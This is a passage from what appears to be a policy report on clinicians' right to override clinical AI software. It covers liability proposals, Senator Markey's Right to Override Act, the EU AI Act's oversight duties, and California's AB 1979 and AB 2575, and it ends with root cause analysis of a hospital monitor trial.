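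The doctor could in theory recover part of the cost from the software company. But the doctor would have to prove the company liable, which is the difficulty the patient was avoiding, and the company's contract may rule out such a claim.

One objection is that the hospital usually pays, so the doctor loses little. Lawton and colleagues reply that the hospital pays only because a court has found the doctor at fault. That finding can damage a career, and they note that clinicians involved in safety incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and even suicide. A more serious weakness is that their argument is a prediction from the structure of the law, and they do not identify any clinician who has been held liable for an AI system's error. It is also unclear how far AI differs from other machines that doctors rely on without understanding, such as the automated readers of heart tracings that they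 mention.

The prediction still matters if clinicians believe it, because Lawton and colleagues expect many of them to respond by turning the software off. The law would then be causing under-reliance, and a hospital that looked only for faults in the software would miss the cause.

### Proposals to share the liability

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) is a white paper that proposes changes to both the software and the law. It was funded by the MPS Foundation, a research charity linked to an organisation that defends doctors against claims. The paper reports a study in which NHS clinicians held mock consultations with actors, using different kinds of simulated AI support. The decisions they faced were whether to start a patient on insulin and whether to advise a caesarean section. They generally preferred a version that showed relevant information, such as the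 risk of a complication, without recommending what to do. Clinicians widely agreed that they would be liable for any harm. "Am I going to put my GMC registration on the line", one asked, referring to their licence to practise.

The white paper therefore recommends that AI tools give clinicians information but no recommendations until product liability law has changed. After that, developers and the organisations that deploy a tool should share liability with clinicians, who would remain responsible for their own decisions. The white paper calls this arrangement "clinician responsibility plus". One reason for it is that a developer who may have to pay for errors has an incentive to prevent them, and can fix a fault for every hospital at once.

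The case for shared liability is stronger than the case for withholding recommendations. Information and recommendations are hard to separate, because a nurse who sees a sepsis score displayed in red will take it as a prompt to act. A patient's lawyer could use an ignored risk score against a clinician as effectively as an ignored instruction. The trials in which AI advice improved doctors' plans tested recommendations, so withholding them could make patients' care worse. The study covered only two specialties in one country. It also recorded clinicians' preferences, and clinicians who dislike being told what to do may still treat patients better when a good system gives them recommendations.

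The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to cover software, and the new rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. After Brexit, the UK doesn't have to follow. Another idea, which Lawton and colleagues take from the legal scholars Smith and Fotheringham, is an insurance pool that clinicians and software companies both pay into. Patients could get compensation without first establishing who was at fault. The pool would need to charge more for tools with worse records, or a company could pass the cost of its errors on to everyone else. California has considered a narrower measure that would limit developers' use of the superseding-cause defence, the argument that the clinician's decision broke the link between the software and the harm.

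Berz would change what courts expect of clinicians, so that doctors would have to justify rejecting AI advice only if the tool has regulatory approval, suits the patient, can explain its output in clinical terms, and is endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines in England. Some scholars have argued that once a machine is demonstrably better than doctors, malpractice law will require doctors to use it in some areas of diagnosis. Berz answers that better average performance is not enough, because a system that beats the average doctor may not beat the particular doctor using it, and it may do worse for patients who were rare in its training data.

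If those conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the advice needs a reason grounded in evidence, such as a known bias in the tool or a patient outside its intended use. Berz rules out "mere unease or anecdotal dissatisfaction" as a reason to decline a tool's general use. If the conditions don't hold, the doctor keeps full discretion. A doctor who follows an endorsed tool within its limits would normally be acting reasonably even if the advice proves wrong. Courts could also draw conclusions against a company or hospital that failed to keep or disclose records under its control, so it would no longer benefit from secrecy.

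This fits the evidence on overriding fairly well. It would protect Adam Hart, who could point to a dialysis catheter, and put more pressure on the endoscopists who dismissed correct findings because they "did not feel right". But it relies heavily on explanations, which did not protect clinicians from the biased model that Jabbour and colleagues tested. An explanation may make a decision easier to defend in court without making it safer. An endorsement can also go out of date, since endorsing one version of Epic's sepsis model would provide little information about the other.

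Protecting doctors who reasonably follow endorsed advice also leaves injured patients without compensation if they can't prove a defect in the software. Berz's proposal would therefore work better alongside product liability reform than in place of it.

None of these reforms would have done much for naviHealth coordinators, who risked losing their jobs for approving too many days even if no patient was harmed and no court was involved. Liability rules can reduce the legal risk of overriding AI advice, but whoever sets the performance targets can still punish employees for doing so, which is why Senator Markey's federal proposal includes protection against retaliation.

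## The Right to Override Act and the European duty to allow overrides

Senator Ed Markey's Right to Override Act would require employers and insurers to let clinicians override software. The European Union's AI Act puts much of that duty on the companies that make the software. US device law takes a third approach and exempts some software from regulation as a device if clinicians can check the basis for its advice. The rules differ in which parts of a working override they secure:

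| Rule | Ability | Authority | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (not yet law) | Yes, through the employer's policy | Yes, within the limits of the clinician's licence | From the employer, but not from patients' lawsuits |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from August 2028 for medical devices) | Yes, through the software's design | Only for the people the hospital puts in charge of oversight | No |
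| FDA independent-review condition (in force) | No, though it encourages companies to explain the advice | No | No |

### Whom and what the bill covers

Markey introduced the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), S. 2997, on 9 October 2025. It protects anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, from physicians to home health aides. It also protects people who decide coverage for a health plan, a group that appears to include naviHealth's care coordinators.

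The duties apply to businesses and public bodies of any size that pay a health care professional for work, including hospitals, insurers and a school nurse's office. A hospital would owe the same duties to independent doctors who have the right to admit patients there.

The definition of the software is also broad. It covers algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as models that learn from data, if they produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis, so it probably includes ordinary drug alerts.

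The bill defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the software's output. This definition might not cover Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids to a woman on dialysis. If the software only flagged possible sepsis and the hospital's protocol called for the fluids, Hart contradicted the protocol, not the software. He could argue that the bill also forbids employers to substitute software's output for a clinician's independent judgment, and that a protocol does this when it turns every alert into an order. The bill would be clearer if it also covered treatment that a hospital requires because of an alert.

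### Policies, training and a committee

An employer that uses such software would need a policy that lets clinicians override it "in a timely manner" when they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The decision must fall within the clinician's scope of practice, the work their licence allows. A nurse could therefore reject a sepsis score but not prescribe a different treatment. She wouldn't need a doctor's approval to reject the score, as nurses at UC Davis reportedly did.

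It is unclear whether the bill would allow hard stops. A hospital could argue that a phone call to a pharmacist, like the one in the Pennsylvania trial, still allows a timely override, but a doctor could argue that a decision needing a pharmacist's permission is no longer the doctor's own. If courts agreed with the doctor, the bill would forbid even the few hard stops Strom would keep, such as the one for isotretinoin in pregnancy, because it contains no exception for them.

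Employers would also have to train clinicians and tell them which tools are in use. The training would have to cover how to use each tool, when and how to override it, how its developers built it and with what data, and its limitations, including possible bias. This would give clinicians some of the knowledge they need to override well, but not the time, because the bill sets no rules on staffing or workload.

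Each employer would need a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers and with members from any union that represents the clinicians. The committee would advise on policy, meet at least quarterly and report its findings. Clinicians could also give feedback directly, for example about a tool they often have to override because it is wrong. The employer would have to review the findings and feedback, but would not have to repair or withdraw a faulty tool.

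The bill doesn't require employers to test the software's accuracy either. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor who spoke at the hearing where Markey presented the bill, told senators that every health care organisation should have a process for vetting AI software, according to MeriTalk. A hospital without such a process could comply with the bill and still leave its nurses to discover that a tool is bad while using it on patients.

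### Limits on sharing override data

The bill defines override data as any data about whether clinicians followed or departed from the software's output. It would bar employers from sharing such data about a specific clinician, or about a group whose members someone could reasonably identify. MeriTalk describes this as anonymity for clinicians who override the software. But the bill doesn't restrict collecting the data, so the hospital's system could still record who dismissed each alert.

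If "sharing" includes giving the data to a manager, this rule would make a target like naviHealth's hard to enforce. A manager can't keep a coordinator's cases within 1% of the software's projections without seeing how far that coordinator departed from them.

But the rule could hide bad decisions. A hospital would struggle to identify a doctor who keeps dismissing correct warnings, or to ask a nurse what she noticed that the software missed. Investigators also need override records to find faulty alerts. The bill lets employers review how well the software performs, so they could still study pooled data, but on a small unit even pooled data might identify the only nurse on the night shift.

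The bill doesn't define "sharing". If the bill allows a safety team to examine individual records without passing names to managers, most investigations could go ahead. It would be safer to write that permission into the bill and restrict how employers can use the records.

Employers may share the data only when they inform patients about decisions in their own care, or in legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law. So a patient's lawyer could still use the record of a dismissed warning against the clinician.

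### Punishment and enforcement

The bill bans "adverse employment action" against a clinician for an override that meets its terms. Such action includes dismissal, demotion, a more burdensome schedule, a poor performance review, a denied pay rise and the loss of admitting privileges.

A separate whistleblower section covers everyone who works for the employer, including non-clinicians. The employer could not retaliate against them for reporting a possible violation to the employer or a government agency, asking a union for help, testifying, or discussing the matter with a co-worker.

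| Violation | Who can act | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| No proper override policy, training or committee | Office for Civil Rights at the Department of Health and Human Services; state attorneys general | Civil penalties, court orders |
| Punishing a clinician for an override | Department of Labor; the clinician; state attorneys general | Penalties of up to $76,987, or $769,870 for repeat violations; in a lawsuit, up to triple damages plus $5,000 to $20,000 per violation |
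| Retaliating against a whistleblower | Department of Labor; the whistleblower; state attorneys general | The same, but with $10,000 to $100,000 per violation in place of the $5,000 to $20,000 |

State privacy regulators could also sue over any of these violations. A nurse whose hospital has no override policy could complain to the Office for Civil Rights, but the bill gives her no right to sue over the missing policy. She could sue if the hospital punished her for an override, and an arbitration clause in her contract would not stop her.

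For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burden of proof from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. Clinicians would have to show that the override contributed to the punishment. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the override. A naviHealth coordinator dismissed for approving too many days would have a strong case, because the overrides would have pushed the total over the target.

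The bill does not protect clinicians from a patient's malpractice or negligence claim over an override. This is consistent with the argument that clinicians should have authority because they are accountable for the outcome. But the mock-jury experiments suggest that clinicians face legal pressure to follow AI warnings, and the bill does not remove that pressure.

Many doctors want more than this. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, report that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients.

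As of December 2026, LegiScan's *US SB2997* (2025) lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on the day Markey introduced it. Its three sponsors are all Democrats. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### The sponsors' case and the objections

The sponsors argue that AI used in health care may be untested or biased, and that workers often can't override it or face sanctions if they do. In *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), published by his office, Markey says workers deserve to know "they will not be fired" for disagreeing with such systems. Mary Turner, president of National Nurses United, adds that health care corporations are using AI to replace nurses' judgment and cut staff. The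 American Federation of Teachers, whose members include health care workers, and the Communications Workers of America also endorsed the bill.

The announcement gives no figures on how often employers punish clinicians for overriding software. National Nurses United's own survey covered whether nurses could change a score, not whether they were punished for doing so. STAT's reporting on naviHealth is better evidence that penalties exist, but it concerns only one company. The case for the bill therefore rests more on the unfairness of such penalties than on evidence that they are common.

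The objections below come from disputes over state bills but are also relevant to Markey's bill. One concerns overrides that harm patients. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* opposed a California bill that would have barred hospitals from taking adverse action over an override "even when a patient is harmed". The governor vetoed the bill in September 2026.

Markey's bill has the same weakness, because it protects any override the clinician judges appropriate and has no exception for reckless decisions. A hospital could argue that it was disciplining a doctor for poor care, but the poor care and the override might be the same act. The bill would probably protect the endoscopists who rejected correct findings because the AI's answer "did not feel right". An exception for recklessness and bad faith would address much of this objection while still protecting clinicians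 who make honest mistakes.

The objection about cost also comes from California. Capitol Weekly reports that opponents of the state's bill warned against disrupting cost-saving AI while the federal government cuts health spending by more than $1 trillion over a decade. It cites a 2023 estimate that wider use of AI could reduce health spending by 5% to 10% a year. But that estimate covers AI throughout health care, and a right to override would threaten only savings that depend on clinicians following advice they think is wrong. The bill's direct costs are a more specific concern, especially for small employers. A two-doctor practice that uses ordinary drug alerts would need a training programme and a committee that meets quarterly.

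In April 2026 testimony on state AI bills, the Illinois Health and Hospital Association (IHA, 2026) warned that overly broad liability could impede new tools and that inconsistent laws could impose duplicate or conflicting duties on hospitals. Markey's bill creates no new claims for patients but lets employees sue for triple damages. It also leaves state laws and union contracts in force, so a hospital group that operates in several states could face several definitions of an override. Stronger local protections for workers would also survive, such as the promise about staffing software that nurses won at Keck Medicine.

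### Europe's duty to build in an override

If the AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk, its supplier must enable the people who oversee it to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Those people must also be able to stop the system safely or decide not to use it. The supplier has to help them understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias. It can build these measures into the product or specify steps for the hospital to take.

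This is an efficient way to give clinicians the ability to override, because one change to a product reaches every hospital that buys it. It is less certain to give them the authority. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but those people need not include the nurse at the bedside. If a hospital chose a senior physician, a nurse in Hart's position would still have to find that physician before anyone could take the patient off the protocol.

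*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that the AI Act puts clinicians in a weak position, because they answer for overseeing a system that a company designed and a hospital chose, and they can't verify its instructions. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for health care facilities, recommends structured override procedures as good practice. These would help, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 stops an employer from punishing a clinician who uses them. Protection would have to come from other law, such as national employment rules.

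Medical software is high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess it before sale. Official guidance reproduced by the law firm Hogan Lovells includes devices in classes IIa, IIb and III but excludes basic devices in class I, the lowest-risk class. According to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, the vast majority of AI medical devices need an outside assessment, including software for diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support.

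These requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the requirements for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Emergency triage systems, which the Act lists separately, must comply from 2 December 2027.

Many older tools will be exempt even then. A company that puts a system on the EU market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital could therefore still be using an exempt sepsis score in the 2030s.

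Article 14 might also never fully apply to medical devices. The amended Act requires the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already gives patients equal or better protection, so that companies can skip the matching parts of the AI Act. Article 14 is among the requirements the Commission can limit. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would exempt medical devices from most of the Act, according to Hogan Lovells.

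### The US exemption for advice that clinicians can check

Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, decision software can avoid regulation as a device only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. For exempt software, clinicians take over part of the regulator's job of checking whether the advice is sound.

The condition doesn't require any software to allow overrides. A company that can't or won't explain its software's recommendations can still seek to sell the product as a regulated device. The condition doesn't bind hospitals either. A hospital could buy exempt software and discipline nurses who departed from its advice, and the software would remain exempt.

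Clinicians do gain information, which can give them better grounds for an override. If Hart's alert had listed the facts behind it without including dialysis, he could have shown the charge nurse what the software had missed. But the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues showed that clinicians can miss a mistake even when they can review the reasoning.

The exemption also excludes software for urgent decisions, where nurses most need a quick override. It therefore gives a company that sells a sepsis alert no reason to explain the alert's scores. Markey's bill would let a nurse reject the alert even if she couldn't see how the software reached its score.

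## California signs one bill on clinical judgment and vetoes another

Markey's bill stalled in committee, but on 31 August 2026 California's legislature passed a narrower one, AB 2575, which would have barred employers from punishing health workers solely because they overrode AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. The same day he signed AB 1979, which requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps so that clinicians keep their own judgment when AI informs a patient's care.

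The California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, sponsored AB 1979 and co-sponsored AB 2575 with the California Federation of Labor Unions. Unions had pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills, and he signed seven (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). He was therefore willing to limit AI at work, but both of the bills he vetoed would have protected health care workers.

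| | AB 1979 (signed) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Take reasonable steps so that licensed clinicians can use independent judgment | Do not punish workers solely for overriding or relying on AI |
| Who must comply | Health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices | Employers of workers who provide direct patient care |
| Who enforces it | Professional licensing boards | The state Labor Commissioner |
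| Patients' lawsuits | No change | Developers and hospitals lose one defence |
| Information for staff about the tools | None | None in the final text |

### The duty that became law

The new law's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), covers AI systems whose predictions, recommendations or similar outputs help with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. Whenever such an output informs a patient's care, the provider must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed clinician "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed in 2026.

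The law does not define "reasonable steps." A hospital might argue that a written policy and an on-call physician are enough, and a nurse might respond that the policy is worthless if her supervisor ignores it.

The law also bars providers from using AI to independently perform clinical functions legally reserved for licensed people, or to instruct unlicensed staff in performing them. For example, a clinic could not have software guide an unlicensed assistant through an assessment that only a nurse may carry out. Reminders and other messages that need no professional judgment are exempt.

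Enforcement against hospitals is weak. The state's medical boards can act against physicians who break the law, and a licensing board can seek a court order if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. The boards also keep their existing powers. But the law sets no penalty for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps, gives clinicians no new right to complain or sue, and doesn't mention retaliation.

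The bill started out stricter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the early April version would have banned using AI to replace a licensed professional's judgment in assessing patients, educating them or handing them over to a colleague. The committee proposed instead requiring providers to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely on" the software's output. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that legislators later amended the bill to drop this rule and require only "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' judgment.

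The dropped rule concerned how a hospital makes decisions, while the one in the final law concerns what clinicians are able to do. If a doctor is free to disagree with the software but approves every recommendation without reviewing it, the hospital probably complies with the final law, though it might not have complied under the earlier wording.

The amendments helped nurses in another respect. The earlier text protected a professional's judgment "when reviewing and approving a clinical decision". The final text protects it throughout any care that the software informs, which better fits the situation of a bedside nurse who has to carry out someone else's instruction.

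The final version also benefited hospitals by placing the duties in the code that governs professions and businesses. Earlier versions placed them in the law that licenses health facilities, where a wilful or repeated violation is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 or 180 days in jail.

The hospitals' position changed along with the bill's text. On 24 June, the California Hospital Association still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to its *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). Its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) shows that it was neutral by the end of the session. The Medical Board of California, which regulates the state's physicians, was also neutral, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The hospitals' neutrality suggests that they expect the law to require little that they don't already do.

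### How AB 2575 shrank

Assemblymember Liz Ortega's AB 2575 was cut even more in the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) describes the broad version from early April. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) shows the June cuts, and GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the text that reached the governor.

| Provision in early April | What legislators did with it |
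|---|---|
| Providers give staff and affected patients detailed information about each tool, at least 90 days before first using it | Limited it in June to staff who asked; deleted it in late August |
| Providers tell staff that they may override the tool | Deleted it in June |
| Employers may not use technology to replace a worker's judgment | Deleted it by June |
| Employers may not punish workers for overriding or complying with technology | Limited it in April to punishment "based solely on" the override or reliance |
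| Defendants may not blame harm on a clinician's failure to override | Kept it, but added exceptions |

The dropped provisions would have let staff ask for a summary of a tool's intended patients, known limitations, validation and measured performance. A nurse who received a sepsis alert could have learned how often such alerts were right, which might have helped her decide when to reject one and defend her decision afterwards. The final bill would have protected her from punishment for overriding the alert, but it would not have required anyone to tell her that she could.

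SB 503, which Newsom also signed, only partly fills the gap. According to Nonalgorithmic, the bill requires developers and the organisations that use their tools to identify, document and reduce certain risks of biased impact. But a tool can treat all patient groups alike and still raise mostly false alarms.

Legislators also narrowed which software the bill covered. The April text covered tools based on clinical guidelines, so it would have included an ordinary drug-interaction checker. The final text covered only AI systems, defined as machines that infer from their input how to generate an output. A checker that looks up two drugs in a fixed list probably falls outside that definition.

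### Punishment for one reason or for several

The words "based solely on" were probably the most important amendment to AB 2575. They limited the bill's ban on punishing workers to cases where the override, or the reliance on the software, was the employer's whole reason. Without them, an employer could not have punished a worker for an override even if it had other reasons as well.

Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse both for overriding an alert and for arriving late twice in the same month. If the hospital can show that the lateness was a real reason for the dismissal, she would probably lose under AB 2575. She would have a much better chance under Markey's federal bill, which would only require her to show that the override contributed to her dismissal.

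The change addressed a concern raised on 17 April by a committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers. Members worried that the bill could shield employees from professional accountability and place all of it on the employer. The amendment, made within weeks, also stated that workers still had to meet the standard of care and stay within the work their licence allows.

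By August, the list of duties had grown to include following the employer's standard procedures and written policies. That addition alone would have let a hospital defeat the protection by adopting a policy of obeying the software. The final text therefore excluded policies that require workers to accept, defer to or refrain from overriding the software's output.

The result was fairly sensible. A hospital could have disciplined a nurse who dismissed a warning without examining the patient, because failing to examine a possibly septic patient is poor care with or without a computer alert. If she had examined the patient and reached a reasonable conclusion that turned out to be wrong, the hospital could not have disciplined her just for disagreeing with the software.

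Under the bill, a hospital also could not have punished a nurse merely for following a tool it had told staff to use. This was useful because a rule that protected only overrides would have given nervous staff a reason to reject good advice.

The bill would probably have made a naviHealth-style target illegal in a hospital, because a manager who punishes the workers who depart from the software most often is punishing them for overriding it. But the bill covered only workers who provide direct patient care, so it probably would not have helped naviHealth's own coordinators, who manage coverage for an insurer.

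### The unions' case

The unions' main argument is that nurses often take the blame when software fails, even though hospitals choose it and require nurses to use it. The Senate's floor analysis, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), summarises the nurses' position this way and includes the Labor Federation's claim that workers who disregard automated recommendations have few protections. Ortega said that employers press staff to defer to AI, and that staff may then face professional and legal blame for doing so.

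This is a good argument for protecting both overrides and reliance, and it doesn't depend on clinicians being better than the software. Even the endoscopists who rejected too much correct advice would have needed to know that their employer would judge them on their care, not on how often they agreed with the software. Otherwise, clicking "accept" is the easiest way to stay out of trouble, and the hospital loses an accurate record of when its staff disagree with the tool.

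There is little evidence that employers retaliate against workers who override AI. The floor analysis sets out the sponsors' arguments at length but includes no count of workers punished for an override. The Labor Federation cites a Virginia Tech study in which systems meant to predict patients' risk of death often failed to recognise critical problems. That finding is a reason to distrust such systems, but it isn't evidence of retaliation.

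The unions also wanted to stop companies from using clinicians as scapegoats, as the California Nurses Association (2026) put it. California already bars a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. But a developer can still argue that the clinician should have caught the error, and that failing to do so was a superseding cause of the harm.

AB 2575 would have removed that argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software. Suppose a jury thinks a developer deserves 70% of the blame for a patient's injury and the nurse who followed the faulty advice deserves 30%. If the nurse's failure to override is a superseding cause, the developer owes nothing. Without that defence, the developer remains liable but can still ask the jury to put some blame on the nurse.

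So the clause would not have made clinicians immune. Defendants could have argued that other people were at fault, disputed that the software caused the harm, or shown that they had warned the hospital about the tool's limitations. The clause also didn't apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians. But it would have made it harder for everyone behind the tool to avoid liability by blaming the last person who used it, which is much of what Lawton and colleagues fear.

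### The case made by doctors and hospitals

According to the Senate's floor analysis, opponents included the California Hospital Association, the California Medical Association, Kaiser Permanente, Sutter Health, Stanford Health Care, Scripps Health, the University of California and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates.

A doctors' association opposed the bill even though it would have protected doctors. One likely reason is that many physicians are also employers, or share responsibility for treatment that nurses carry out. A nurse's protected override could conflict with a physician's plan.

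The opponents' best argument is that the bill could endanger patients by discouraging hospitals from correcting clinicians' mistakes. Hospitals review cases to find dangerous habits and correct them. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the coalition warned that an employer could face liability for addressing a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. Even a hospital that would eventually win might hesitate to act if each warning to a clinician could lead to a state investigation. This is a serious concern because clinicians commonly rejected good advice in the experiments on overriding, and somebody has to be able to correct those who do.

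The coalition overstated the point, however, when it told senators that the bill would leave providers with "no ability" to address harm from an override. The final text let employers enforce the standard of care, so the hospitals' complaint that they could not act "even when a patient is harmed" holds only where the worker's care otherwise met that standard.

Opponents also said that hospitals review every AI tool before use and monitor it afterwards, and that clinicians already keep full oversight. The first claim is doubtful. In a 2022 survey by California's attorney general, many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, according to an earlier legislative analysis on the same CalMatters page. If the second claim is true, a ban on punishing overrides should rarely affect hospitals, although they would still have to answer baseless complaints.

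The hospitals' objection about paperwork was stronger in April than in August, when they could have met most of the disclosure duty by passing on information that the vendor had attested was accurate. Legislators deleted the duty days after the coalition's letter of 18 August. The hospitals still opposed the bill, so discipline and liability evidently mattered more to them than the paperwork.

### The governor's objection

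According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise. The Labor Commissioner mostly enforces employment law.

The legislature had tried to prevent this in the bill's final text, which required the commissioner to decide only why the employer had acted, not whether the worker had met the standard of care. But the two questions are hard to separate. If a hospital says it disciplined a nurse for delaying sepsis treatment, and the nurse says it punished her for rejecting an alert, the obvious way to test the hospital's explanation is to ask whether the delay was poor care.

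An investigator can often avoid that question. The hospital may have ignored similar delays when no alert was involved, or a manager may have complained by email only about the override. Without such evidence, the case depends on clinical judgment, and Newsom's objection is sound. A future bill could address it by having the commissioner refer clinical questions to the relevant licensing board.

The objection is about who should decide these disputes, so it does not rule out a protected right if someone else decided them. It also does not apply to the liability clause, which courts would have applied. According to Nonalgorithmic, the veto message did not discuss that clause.

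Supporters would struggle to override the governor's veto. The bill received 51 votes in the Assembly in August, three short of the two-thirds majority an override requires.

### The dialysis patient under both bills

Adam Hart refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient in Nevada, but his case is a good test of the two California bills. Suppose it had happened in California with both bills in force, and the hospital had given him a written warning.

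Under AB 1979, Hart could argue that the hospital failed to protect his independent judgment when the charge nurse told him to give the fluid because of an alert. The hospital could reply that the charge nurse is also a licensed professional, and that a physician was available and did change the treatment. The law doesn't settle whose judgment should prevail when two clinicians disagree. Even if Hart was right, the law gives him no way to challenge the warning, though he could cite the law in a grievance.

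The abandoned April wording would have suited him better. If nobody examined the woman before the instruction to give fluids, the decision looks very much like one based solely on the software's output.

AB 2575 would have let him complain to the Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated and ordered temporary relief. He would first have had to show that he overrode the software and not just the protocol, and whether he could have done so is as uncertain as it is under the federal bill.

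The outcome would then have depended on the wording of the protocol. If it required nurses to give fluids to every patient the software flagged, Hart could argue that it made him defer to the output, so the hospital could not justify its warning to him by saying he broke the protocol. If it required nurses to give fluids unless a physician ordered otherwise, the hospital could argue that it had punished him for failing to call a physician. A careful hospital would choose the second wording, which is also safer for patients because it gives the nurse a physician to call.

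Suppose Hart had obeyed the alert and the fluid had filled the woman's lungs. AB 2575 would have stopped the hospital from disciplining him solely for relying on the alert, but not for ignoring a dialysis catheter he could see. Her family could still have sued him, but neither the hospital nor the developer could have argued that his failure to refuse ended its own liability.

### Software that acts first

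Both bills assume that a clinician stands between the software and the patient, an assumption that is already becoming less reliable. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews some prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which the software could handle renewals in that class without a doctor approving each one.

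Clinicians normally override advice by rejecting it before anyone acts on it. Once the software has issued the prescription, a clinician who disagrees has to undo what the software did. If the pharmacy hasn't filled the prescription, a doctor can cancel it or a pharmacist can refuse to fill it. If the patient has been taking the drug for a week, the clinician has to call the patient and perhaps order a blood test.

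Renewals are among the safer places to try this, because the patient has usually taken the drug before. The danger is that something has changed since, such as the patient's kidneys starting to fail or a new prescription for warfarin. The software may not have that information, and there may be no nurse in the room to notice.

Reviewing the first 250 renewals is a real but limited safeguard. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 120 wrong renewals in 10,000. If a doctor then checked one renewal in 20 at random, they would see about six of the 120. The override rate would be close to zero, mostly because no doctor had checked most of the renewals.

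Checking every case would restore the ordinary override but remove much of the benefit. Newsom faced a similar choice with SB 903, the other health care bill he vetoed. It would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Nonalgorithmic reports that he thought the bill's restrictions were too broad, including requiring a professional to directly approve routine screening decisions.

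AB 1979 appears to rule out a Utah-style scheme in California's clinics, since prescribing is a licensed function and the software would perform it independently. But a clinic could have a doctor approve renewals in batches of several hundred, spending a second on each patient, and a court would have to decide whether the software was still acting "independently".

Where the law allows software to act alone, someone needs the ability, authority and protection to pause the whole system as well as to cancel a single prescription. The pause must not leave patients who are about to run out of medicine without a refill. Authority to order it is harder to arrange when no clinician is responsible for any particular renewal. A pharmacist who halts thousands of renewals over a suspected fault also costs the company far more than a nurse who rejects one alert, so the pharmacist has more reason to fear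 punishment if there was no fault.

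## Root cause analysis of distrust, worked through on a patient monitor at UC Davis

Root cause analysis is meant to help a hospital find out why its staff reject a tool and what it should repair, which a law protecting overrides doesn't do. This section applies it to UC Davis Health's trial of a wearable patient monitor. The hospital dropped the monitor after about a year, and at least one nurse had come to distrust its alerts. No published root cause analysis of the trial is known, so this example is an illustration built from public documents instead of the interviews and records that a real team would use.

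### Where the method came from

Root cause analysis began in manufacturing engineering, according to *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis* (Bowie, Skinner and de Wet, 2013). The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 US health care organisations and programmes, has required it after serious incidents since 1995, according to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals, later adapted rules for describing causes from a 1999 aviation report on maintenance errors. In 2001 it ranked safety fixes by strength, based on a scheme for protecting workers.

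Hospitals still often investigated an accident and then had the same accident again. A panel convened by the National Patient Safety Foundation, a US non-profit, tried to improve the method in *RCA2* (2015). The name, pronounced "RCA squared", stands for root cause analysis and action, because the panel thought an analysis was a waste of time unless the hospital acted on it and measured the result.

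### From an event to a repair

A hospital first chooses which events to analyse. It scores each one by how likely it is to recur and by the worst harm it could plausibly have caused, even if nobody was hurt. On the Veterans Affairs scoring chart, any event that could plausibly have killed a patient gets the top score and is analysed, however rare. Hospitals can also group similar events and review them together every three or six months.

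The hospital then appoints a team of four to six people, which should include an expert in the work concerned and someone new to it. The team interviews the people involved in the event but doesn't include them, since guilt or self-interest could distort the findings. The team should start within 72 hours and finish within 30 to 45 days.

The team draws a timeline, visits the site, inspects the equipment, and compares what happened with what should have happened. It interviews people one at a time, without their supervisors. It asks why an action made sense to the person at the time, a central question that the National Patient Safety Foundation takes from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. The team keeps asking why until it finds causes beyond "human error", because another competent person in the same conditions could make the same mistake.

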